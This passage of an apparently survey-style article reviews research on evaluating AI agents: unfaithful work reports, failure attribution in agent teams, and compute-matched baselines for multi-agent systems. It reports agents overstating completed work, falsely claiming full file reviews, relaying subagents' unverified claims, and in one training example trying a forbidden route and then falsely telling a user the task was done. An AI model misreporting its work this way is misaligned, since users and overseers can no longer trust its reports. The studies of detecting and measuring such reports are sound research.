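The judges in these tests were also fairly old models, and they gave one verdict on a whole episode. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, had GPT-6 Astra break a coding agent's report into individual claims and check each against the log of the work. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they just asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. They caution that their own annotations may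 share some of the detector's errors. Even so, requiring a judge to cite the record behind each claim looks much more promising than asking it for an overall impression.

### What coding agents overstate

Coding agents usually finish with a written account of their work, which can mislead in more ways than a single claim of success. Yang and colleagues collected 339 claims from real sessions that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a developer challenged them. In 69% of these claims, the agent had overstated what it had achieved. The overstatements took three main forms, and a few claims showed more than one.

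| Type of overstatement | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The work is complete, but a required part is missing | 32.4% | The agent updated one form and announced that all changes were in place, while other controls on the page still worked the old way |
| The program handles a certain condition, but it doesn't | 20.9% | The agent raised a default limit on search results, but the page's own searches overrode it |
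| An intermediate step proves the final result | 16.5% | A plugin started in an isolated test, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung |

In one case, a developer asked an agent to update a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code project). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done." The pull request still showed conflicts, because the agent had pushed to the main repository while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's separate copy. This kind of false success is hard to spot because the tests and the push were both real, and an automatic check that only ran the tests would have passed it.

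In a separate sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This figure covers both successful and failed tasks and counts even a long report with one wrong detail, so it measures something different from the two rates in the table above. In the cases that developers had challenged, resolving the problem took a median of three more user messages and almost six minutes of the agent's working time.

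Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents claim to have read everything they were supposed to read when they haven't. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. The files fitted into every model's context, and a file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Agents still left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have done a full review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the unread files.

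Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading. The share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents falsely claimed a full review 409 times. Only 366 runs touched every file, so at most 366 claims of a full review were true. At least 53% of these claims were therefore false, compared with roughly 7% of the success claims in Advani's customer-service episodes.

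Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. These rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary work. They made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims.

### Agents that finish and carry on

In the example of 100 requests, the agent claimed success every time it completed a task. Some agents often complete a task without claiming success. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models through 1,000 episodes in simulated homes, with tasks like turning on a lamp. Each agent saw only camera images and had to end the episode with a report on the state of the task. One score measured whether the home ended in the right state, and a second also required a correct report.

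Two of the models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. But Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported correctly in 37.1% of all episodes, and InternVL3.5-38B in only 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps, mostly moving around the home, without ever reporting. It would therefore score much lower than Doubao-Seed-1.8 if success required a report, but about the same if only the state of the home counted.

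Reducing an agent's false reports can also make it more likely to end an episode without a report. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues told agents whenever an object was out of reach or their path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of episodes it ended without a report rose by 8.5 points, and its full success rate rose by only 0.9 points. Anyone making an agent more cautious about claiming success should check that it still stops when it's done.

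### When a false report earns full marks

When an evaluation checks only the end state and not the agent's messages, what the agent tells the user doesn't affect its score. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training, in which an agent had to deliver some audio clips by an approved route. In two attempts, it tried a forbidden route first and the tool rejected the call. The agent apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it falsely told the user that it had delivered the clips. Both attempts received full reward because the agent later got permission and delivered the clips properly.

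The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it receives a higher reward than the alternatives. The truthful and false messages received the same reward, so training did not favour the truthful one. The same is true when the task fails, because the check gives zero whether the agent admits the failure or hides it.

A grader that reads the closing message can make the problem worse if it is as easily misled as Advani's judges, by giving false claims of success a higher reward. Smyth and colleagues write that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for reporting that it couldn't do them. That doesn't seem to have solved the problem, since the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 94% of their incomplete file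 reviews.

The obvious remedy is to score the agent's report separately from the task. Yang and colleagues suggest testing such a scorer on three reports of the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get full credit for reporting. The hedged report matters because agents penalized only for false claims would learn to say as little as possible.

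### What the developers measure

AI companies have begun to test their own models for false reports of success and to publish results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

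The published numbers are encouraging but hard to compare. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's card, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its code in 4.6% of cases, down from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when Smyth and colleagues tested the same model, it gave a misleading account in 40 of 100 file reviews, so the improvement evidently doesn't extend to every kind of report. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol. Because those flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, we can't tell how much of the drop, if any, came from fewer false claims.

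### When one agent reports to another

Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 as stating that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". (A subagent is an agent that does part of another agent's work.) This matters for teams because an orchestrator that sees only its workers' reports cannot check whether they are true. If it accepts a false report, it builds the next steps on work that nobody has done and passes the claim on as its own.

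The risk of receiving at least one false report grows with the number of reports. Suppose an orchestrator divides a job among four workers, each as reliable as the airline's agent in the example, which made 8 false claims out of 98. If all four report success and their errors are independent, there is a 29% chance that at least one report is false. An orchestrator that instead gives the same job to several workers and keeps the most convincing result will tend to choose a worker that falsely reports success over one that reports failure.

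Smyth and colleagues ran six models on the file reviews 1,200 times, telling them to use subagents in half the runs and not to in the other half. Agents with subagents were more likely to read every file. But when they left a review incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. This rate was higher than without subagents for the Claude models, and near 100% either way for the GPT models, so having a second agent write the final report didn't make it more candid. Because delegation also left fewer reviews incomplete, the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that more users were misled overall.

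The orchestrator could avoid much of this by checking the results itself. In the airline example, it could call `get_reservation_details` after a worker reports a cancellation, which takes one lookup. When there is too much work to recheck, it could require each worker to name the record that supports its claim and anything it hasn't verified. To find out whether a team does this, evaluators can log every worker's claim as well as the final message, and compare both with the environment.

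## Can a team's failure be traced to one agent and one step?

When a worker agent misinforms an orchestrator and the orchestrator then cancels the wrong flight, the completion rate falls. The rate doesn't show whether the orchestrator's plan, the worker's message or the final tool call was at fault, and each would need a different fix. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for finding the responsible agent and step. One approach is to classify the failure by type, and another is to look for the mistake that caused it.

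### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from 150 records of real runs. Six experts read the records and sorted the problems they found into 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Disobeying the task's specification; disobeying the agent's role; repeating steps; losing conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
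| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Resetting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

Three annotators labelled only 15 trajectories and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is high agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). They worked in rounds and refined the definitions as they went, so the result shows that people who worked out the categories together can apply them consistently, but not that newcomers could. A language model used to label trajectories reached a kappa of 0.77. The full collection now has 1,642 trajectories.

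Cemri and colleagues don't consider the list exhaustive. They drew it from teams that share an orchestrator and a workspace, and *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that the list fits other teams less well. When agents belong to different parties and keep their information private, some failure modes disappear, such as resetting a shared conversation, and new ones arise, such as never discovering that another agent has the capability the task needs.

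A label also doesn't prove a cause. A worker that withholds information may have been told to write short summaries, or may have lost part of the record when the harness trimmed its context. Changing the system and running it again gives better evidence. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, and two redesigns raised its success rate by 9.4 and 15.6 percentage points. That suggests the original design caused some of the failures, although we can't tell which ones from the success rate alone.

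### The earliest decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the responsible step through a counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent $i$ makes a mistake at step $t$. Keep everything before that step, replace the mistake with a correct action, and call the resulting trajectory $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if the correction turns failure into success, in which case the product below equals 1 (otherwise it is 0):

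$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr).$$

A trajectory can contain several decisive errors, so the definition assigns the failure to the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t.$$

This definition assumes that correcting a mistake also makes the later actions correct. Taken literally, that makes almost any early mistake decisive, even one the team soon repaired, because a run with no further mistakes would usually succeed. Song and colleagues avoid this in their study of single agents by ignoring mistakes that the agent itself corrects. The annotators in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) likewise separate repaired mistakes from those that caused the failure.

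The alternative is to correct one action and let the real agents continue. Their behaviour varies between runs, so the correction has an effect on the chance of success:

$$E_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{correct action at } t) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{rerun from } t \text{ without correction}).$$

If the team would succeed in 40% of reruns from step $t$ without a correction, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction caused it. Most benchmark labels come from a person who read the log and judged what a correction would have changed, not from repeated reruns.

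### Who cancelled the flight?

Suppose the airline's customer is ill this time. She still has a basic economy ticket that she bought two weeks ago, so she may cancel only if she has insurance, which she doesn't. A team of two agents handles her request.

| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the database agent for everything in the booking that affects cancellation |
| 2 | Database agent | Calls `get_reservation_details` and receives the full record, which shows no insurance |
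| 3 | Database agent | Reports a basic economy ticket, bought two weeks ago, and leaves out the insurance |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Assumes that she has insurance, gets her consent and orders the cancellation |
| 5 | Database agent | Calls `cancel_reservation` |

One defensible answer, and the one that follows from the earliest-error rule, is that the database agent caused the failure at step 3. The orchestrator asked for everything relevant but received an incomplete report. With an accurate report, the orchestrator would presumably have refused, and no earlier step needed correcting.

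The other candidate is the orchestrator at step 4. It had the policy's insurance requirement and could have asked about insurance before ordering anything. A rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this choice by placing the decisive step where failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent is responsible for catching an earlier mistake and misses it, the missed check is the decisive step. Under this rule, the orchestrator is at fault if its role includes checking eligibility.

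The taxonomy doesn't settle which step is to blame either, since step 3 counts as withholding information and step 4 as not asking for clarification. Step 5 could arguably be blamed too, because the database agent had read the record and could have objected to the order.

Reruns can show which repairs work. Suppose an evaluator restarts the episode at step 3 twenty times with a complete report and twenty times without any correction. If the orchestrator refuses to cancel 18 times with the complete report and 5 times without it, a report form with a compulsory insurance field would prevent most of these cancellations. Telling the orchestrator to confirm insurance before it cancels might work just as well, and a careful developer would do both. Reruns can't establish who deserves the blame, because that depends on how the designer divided the responsibilities.

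### How often do experts agree?

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures have several valid attributions. Three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by only one. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps because one expected the team to start by searching the web, while the other was happy for it to start with code.

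These percentages overstate the disagreement about the main cause, because the experts could mark any number of steps and may have agreed on the worst one. Agreement is higher when annotators have to choose one step under a shared rule. In *TRAJDEBUG*, agreement reached a kappa of 0.91 on 400 failed customer service episodes from τ²-bench, compared with 0.67 on 86 much longer software tasks. The customer service failures are probably easier to label because a written policy and a database determine what the agent should have done.

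Labeling failures by hand is also slow. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, on the 184 failures in Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those through discussion.

### How often do models find the faulty step?

Who&When draws its failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer research questions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o search each log for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half it thought contained the error. GPT-4o named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once (53.5%) and the exact step most often when it read step by step (14.2%). Random guessing would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%, so GPT-4o was barely better than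 chance at finding the exact step.

Newer models do somewhat better. *DeFA* (2026) reports that three of them found the exact step in 22% to 27% of Who&When cases when they read the logs step by step. Those results pool all 184 logs, whereas the 14.2% is an equally weighted average of the scores on 126 short logs and 58 long ones. Pooled the same way, GPT-4o's score would be roughly 13% to 20%, depending on whether it was given the right answer to the original question. The newer models also came within three steps of the error about 60% of the time, but this is a loose measure for the short logs. They have at most ten steps, and a window of three on either side can cover seven of them.

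*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers both single agents and teams, with 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks. It calls a trajectory hallucinated if it ends in a plausible but wrong answer, a broader definition than those of a hallucinated action discussed earlier. For each of the 443 hallucinated trajectories, the task is to find the first step whose correction would have produced the right answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most accurate model with the standard prompt, at 41.1%. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it read step by step, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

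Errors in tool use, such as a missing call or a wrong argument, were much harder to find. The paper's abstract gives 11.6% for these errors, but that is an average over five proprietary models, while the 41.1% beside it is the best model's result. Gemini-2.5-Pro found 14.6% of the tool-use errors, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best on this category, found 19.4%. Random guessing would have found 7.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models struggle to track the state of the environment through a series of calls. If so, evaluators should give the judge a record of what each call changed. In a test like τ²-bench, a program can identify the call that made a wrongful write, although the mistake that led to it may have come several steps earlier.

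These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary failures, because Liu and colleagues removed every trajectory on which four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave the same verdict. Human annotators initially agreed on the responsible step in only 77.9% of cases, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target.

Better logs also help. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. In the flight example, such a log wouldn't show whose job it was to check insurance. Chen and colleagues judged that gaps like this prevent reliable attribution for at least 21% of Who&When's failures. They collected 220 new failures with complete inputs, and an agent that could search these records named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, it found the right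 step in 17%. Letting it rerun the system from suspicious steps raised the 30.3% only to 33.3%.

### Planted errors

Another way to get reliable labels is to create failures deliberately. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark that *ReCast* (2026) describes, inserts an error at one step of successful runs and keeps the runs that then fail. This produced 12,326 failures in which the responsible step is known. *AgenTracer* (2025) produces training data for a small attribution model by inserting faults into successful runs and having an analysing agent correct failed ones.

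But a planted error can be recognisable for reasons unrelated to its effect. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-based classifier that reads each step alone, so it can't check whether one step contradicts another. The classifier found 95% to 100% of the planted errors in two of the systems in Who&When Pro. In the one of those two systems where they also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 found 58.8%.

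In that system, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, because of how the benchmark's designers had resumed the runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, those models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1, which had not been trained on the labels, lost only four points. The trained models had evidently learned to look for where the reasoning stopped, which would not help a developer diagnose a real failure.

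A second benchmark contains both planted and natural failures. A word-based classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The two types come from different mixes of tasks, which explains part of the gap. Still, a method's score on planted errors is weak evidence of how well it will find natural ones.

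### How much of the team's work contributed?

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures which actions contributed to success rather than which caused failure. Its benchmark puts 3 to 20 agents with different skills in an online role-playing game and gives them joint tasks. In one task, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks and a wizard makes a staff.

Once a task succeeds, a language model identifies the action that completed it, such as making the staff. It then works backwards through each round and marks earlier actions that helped an action it has already marked. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of marked actions and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of all actions by all agents, the team's causal collaboration effectiveness is

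$$\mathrm{CCE} = \frac{|\mathcal{C}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}.$$

In one run of the staff task, 12 of 27 actions contributed, for a score of 44.4%. The same score calculated for a single agent shows what share of its actions contributed.

A failed task scores zero by definition, which makes the averages easy to misread. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average, 0.320. It completed only 52% of its tasks, and in those about 61% of its actions contributed to success. Shu and colleagues conclude from the average that less than a third of its actions contributed, but the average includes the zeros for failed tasks. DeepSeek R1-70B averaged 0.125, mostly because it completed only 20% of its tasks. Dividing its average by its completion rate gives about 63% for its successful tasks, slightly higher than Gemini's share. It is clearer to report the completion rate and the share of useful actions in successful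 runs separately.

The judge agreed with a human on 69 of 84 decisions, a kappa of 0.64. Shu and colleagues told the judge to include anything even somewhat helpful, so they treat the score as an upper limit. The score can also miss the value of precautions. An agent that checks a booking and finds nothing wrong may not have helped produce the result in that run, but removing it could be disastrous in the next run. A low score is a reason to look for wasted work, but finding out whether an agent is dispensable requires running the team without it.

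### Using attribution in an evaluation

Automatic attribution is good enough to suggest where a person should look first. In and colleagues had models rank suspicious steps and compared the rankings with the experts' votes. On the longer logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Combining the answers of models from different companies worked better than asking one model several times.

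Attribution is also more useful in aggregate than for a single case. On the longer Who&When logs, all from one system, each of Zhang and colleagues' three methods correctly identified the agent that was most often at fault. But aggregate counts can mislead when the system changes. Suppose the database agent causes 60 failures and the orchestrator 40, and a judge identifies the right agent 66% of the time. Its counts would be about 53 for the database agent and 47 for the orchestrator. If a developer then halves the database agent's failures to 30, the judge's counts would be about 33 and 37. The orchestrator appears to cause ten fewer failures than before, although it still causes 40. If people label a sample of failures before and after the change, the evaluator can estimate and correct this error.

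Comparing a single agent with a team is harder still. Teams tend to produce longer logs, and on Who&When logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in finding the exact step. A judge may therefore miss more of the team's errors because it has more to read. A paper that credits a checking agent with preventing mistakes should compare runs with and without that agent rather than rely on a judge's account of what went wrong. For important failures, an evaluator can correct the suspected step and rerun the episode several times if the harness has saved every agent's full input and a copy of the environment at each step.

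## What must a multi-agent system be compared with?

Rerunning a team without its checking agent shows only whether the checker helped that team. To find out whether the airline needed a team at all, an evaluator has to compare the team with a single agent that had the same advantages. In practice, the two systems usually differ in much more than the number of agents.

### What changes along with the number of agents

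Suppose the airline's new team completes more requests than its old agent did. Any of these differences could be the reason.

| What changed | How it could explain the gain |
|---|---|
| Model | The orchestrator runs on a stronger model than the old agent |
| Prompts | The team has more detailed instructions than the old agent had |
| Tools | One worker has a fare calculator that the old agent lacked |
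| Tool descriptions | The agent that plans can see exactly what each tool requires, or can't |
| Retries | The team tries again after a failed call, while the old agent gave up |
| Stopping rules | The team may take 100 steps and the old agent only 30 |
| Tuning | Engineers spent a month adjusting the team and used the old agent as it came |
| Compute | The team writes several times as much text per request |

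Some changes to a single agent improve its results by as much as the gains that papers report for teams. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro questions that require chaining four facts together. With up to 5,000 tokens of thinking (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), a single agent answered 41.9% correctly and a team of debating agents 47.0%. When they added a few lines to the single agent's prompt telling it to consider several interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5%, 1.5 points behind the team.

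A difference in setup can also handicap the team. In Yang and Shi's customer-service experiment, the orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. Of its orders to change something, 25% were executed as written and 13% named a tool that didn't exist. In a small trial where the orchestrator could see the descriptions, 13 of 18 orders were executed as written. The full experiment's results therefore combine the effect of dividing the work with the effect of hiding the descriptions.

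### Four baselines

No single comparison deals with all of these differences, but a sequence of them can narrow down the explanation. (A do-nothing agent should be in the results too, as a floor.)

| Compare the team with | What a win for the team rules out | What could still explain the win |
|---|---|---|
| A stock single agent | The company would do just as well with an off-the-shelf agent | Any difference in the table above |
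| A single agent that spends the same budget on repeated attempts and a vote | Extra attempts alone are enough | The team's procedure, such as planning and reviewing |
| A single agent that runs the same plan-and-review cycle in one context | The procedure works equally well without separate agents | Any one part of the team |
| The team with one component removed | The removed component is dispensable | Effects of the components that remain |

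The prompts, tools and models should stay the same throughout, as far as the designs allow.

Voting is the comparison papers most often leave out. In this method, which researchers call self-consistency, the same model answers a question several times, with some randomness, and a program picks the most common answer. It takes more computation than one attempt, but no agent reads another's work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which five agents debated. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a vote over the five agents' first answers, taken before any of them had read the others', 74.7%. Comparing the debate only with a single attempt would have hidden that voting without debate did better.

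That pattern is common in the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined. Among the comparisons that also included a sampled baseline, teams beat a single attempt in 123, but in 53 of those they did not beat the sampled baseline. Only about 15 of those 53 leads over a single attempt were large enough to distinguish from chance. We can't infer from these counts how often teams fail in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.

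Voting is harder to apply to an agent that acts, because a vote can't undo a cancellation that one attempt has already made. The evaluator can have the agent propose an action several times and execute the most common proposal, or run each attempt on its own copy of the database and then choose one. In both cases, the choice can't depend on the hidden grader. Counting a task as solved if any of five attempts passes breaks this rule, because the airline wouldn't know which attempt had passed. For long written outputs, where no two answers match, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests one more model call that reads all the attempts and selects or combines them. That call makes the baseline a very small team, but it is still useful to compare with a larger one.

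The budgets don't have to be equal, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule depends on the direction of the difference. Crediting a team with a gain requires a baseline that used at least as much of the resource. Ruling out a gain over single agents in general requires only a baseline that used no more and did at least as well. If the airline's team completes 80% of requests with 20,000 tokens and a single agent completes 82% with 10,000, the team has no gain over single agents on those tasks. If the single agent completes 75% with 10,000, the comparison is inconclusive, because the agent might have done as well as the team with 20,000.

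The one-context baseline separates the effect of the team's procedure from the effect of dividing it among agents. Yang and Shi built a single agent with the same budget as the team. On each turn, its first call updates a plan, quotes the relevant policy and drafts an action, and its second call reviews the draft and acts. With gemini-3.1-flash-lite on telecom tasks, it passed 36% of episodes, compared with 34% for the stock agent and 12% for the team. Since this agent also planned and reviewed, the team's lower score came from either dividing the work or hiding the tool descriptions.

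Such a baseline is usually feasible when every agent runs on the same model, but a team that mixes models has no exact single-model equivalent. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) points out that agents sharing a model differ only in their prompts, tools and place in the workflow, so one model can perform every role in a single conversation. The model can also reuse its stored processing of the text that the roles share.

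Removing a component shows whether it is worth its share of the budget. That share should go to the rest of the team, or the smaller team may do worse simply because it has a smaller budget. In one such test, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, replaced a team's specialists with generic assistants. Accuracy was 54.4% with the assistants and 53.4% with the specialists, so the specialist roles had no measurable benefit.

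Evaluators can also keep every agent but replace their messages with irrelevant ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did this with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, using messages about unrelated questions. On general knowledge questions, the debate scored 56.7% with real messages and 55.0% with irrelevant ones. On a puzzle whose evidence was split among the agents, it scored 18.2% with real messages and 24.8% with irrelevant ones, while a single call with all the evidence scored 92.5%. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and stronger ones may well share evidence better. But the test is easy to run, and a team that does equally well with irrelevant messages isn't benefiting from communication.

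### What "equal compute" can mean

Evaluators have at least six ways to equalise budgets, and a team can win under one and lose under another.

| What is held equal | What it leaves out or depends on |
|---|---|
| Iterations or model calls | A call that writes 5,000 tokens counts the same as one that writes 50 |
| Thinking tokens | Messages between agents are free |
| All generated tokens | Everything the agents read is free |
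| Total tokens read and written | A shared prompt counts again for every agent that reads it |
| Dollars | The result changes with prices, discounts and the choice of model |
| Elapsed time | Work done in parallel is almost free |

Equal calls are generous to teams that talk a lot. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) compares a debate among three agents over three rounds with a vote over nine samples. Both involve nine answers, but from the second round on, each debater also reads the other two. Let $K$ be the number of agents, $T$ the number of rounds, and $r$ the share of a sample's tokens that the answer takes up (the prompt takes up the rest). If each agent reads only the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the debate uses as many total tokens as

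$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent samples. If answers are as long as prompts, then $r = 0.5$ and the debate costs as much as 15 samples. A nine-sample vote would have only 60% of its budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) draws the same lesson for the agents themselves: when the token budget is fixed, what they spend on reading one another they can't spend on reasoning.

A budget for thinking tokens is reliable only if the tokens are counted accurately. Tran and Kiela gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a nominal budget of 1,000 thinking tokens and found similar reported counts when it ran as a single agent (637) and as a team working in sequence (599). But the team's visible thinking was about twice as long (505 words compared with 248). The budget is a guide rather than a limit in the interface, so the two systems may not have had equal budgets.

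Counting the tokens agents read as well as those they write can reverse the advantage. Suppose a single agent reads 57 tokens for each one it writes, and a team reads 100 because several agents need the same policy and conversation. If both may write 1,000 tokens, the team can reason as much as the single agent. If both are instead limited to the 58,000 total tokens the single agent used, the team can write only about 574. Either limit is reasonable, because generated tokens better measure how much each system reasoned, while total tokens are closer to what the company pays for.

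Dollars measure cost most directly. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) recommends using dollar costs to choose a product but not to make scientific comparisons, because prices fall over time and differ between providers. Dollar costs can also be miscalculated. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, and Yang and Shi found that ignoring this discount would have overstated the cost of one Gemini agent by 42%.

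### One ledger for the whole team

In customer service, the length of an episode depends partly on the customer, so a fixed token budget might be plenty for one task and far too small for another. Yang and Shi therefore set the team's budget based on how many tokens the single agent used with the same model in the same domain.

They first ran the single agent 150 times without a limit. Let $\kappa_j$ be the number of tokens written in call $j$, including hidden reasoning, tool arguments and messages between agents. For an episode $e$, the spend $C_e$, the reference budget $B_1$ and the team's ceiling $B$ are

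$$C_e = \sum_{j \in e} \kappa_j, \qquad B_1 = Q_{0.75}\{C_e : e \text{ a single-agent episode}\}, \qquad B = 4B_1,$$

where $Q_{0.75}$ is the 75th percentile. With gemini-3-flash on airline tasks, $B_1$ was 6,672 tokens, so the team could write up to 26,688 in each episode.

All the agents share this one token budget. Before each call, the software checks how many tokens remain, and no single call may write more than $B_1$. When the budget runs low, the team gets a notice to wrap up with the customer and can no longer use tools. When fewer tokens remain than a typical single-agent call uses, the episode ends and the grader scores it as it stands. The simulated customer's tokens don't count toward the budget. Yang and Shi chose a multiple of four because it was the smallest whole number that would not have cut off any of the single agent's calibration episodes, the longest of which used 3.85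 times $B_1$.

They left out input tokens because the single agent in their pilot read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. A limit on total tokens would mostly have counted repeated prompts against the team. The ratio was only about 17 to 1 for a model that reasons at length, so leaving out input makes less difference for that model.

A shared token budget is also fairer to a team than dividing the budget in advance, as Tran and Kiela do, because an agent with an easy job leaves more for the others. The main weakness of this design is that the single agent has no token limit, while the team's limit is four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's use. The test is good for ruling out a gain, since a team that loses under such a high limit is unlikely to have lost because it had fewer tokens than the single agent. A win would be less informative, because the team could have used several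 times as many tokens. To credit the team with a gain, the evaluator would also need to run a single agent that uses the larger budget, such as the plan-and-review agent.

### A large gain without matched compute

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, is the best-known case for teams of agents. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divided research questions among subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, which searched in parallel and reported back. The team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal test. The team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 when asked, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

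The company writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in performance. This correlation doesn't prove that using more tokens improved performance, and the 80% figure can't be applied to the 90.2% gain, which came from a different, internal test. But it makes a comparison between systems with unequal token budgets very hard to interpret. According to the post, single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. If those averages held on the internal test, the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent it beat.

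Anthropic gives three reasons for using the extra tokens: some research is valuable enough to justify them, some involves more information than fits in one model's context, and some divides naturally into searches that can run at the same time. It also says that multi-agent systems were poorly suited at the time to tasks with many dependencies, including most coding. The three reasons are good ones for a company to use a multi-agent system, but they don't show that a single agent with four times the tokens would have done worse.

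### What happened when researchers matched the budgets

This concern predates the current teams. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues re-evaluated three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents debugged their code, searched through alternatives or reflected on their mistakes. The researchers compared them with much simpler strategies. One called GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until the code passed the example tests. This strategy was as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times more. The problems were easy, and Kapoor and colleagues left open whether reflection would help on harder ones. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) found that voting beat debate across several models when budgets were taken into account, and that debate often got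 worse as its budget grew.

Tran and Kiela add a theoretical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything in the single agent's context and $M = g(C)$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that processing information can't add to what it reveals about something else:

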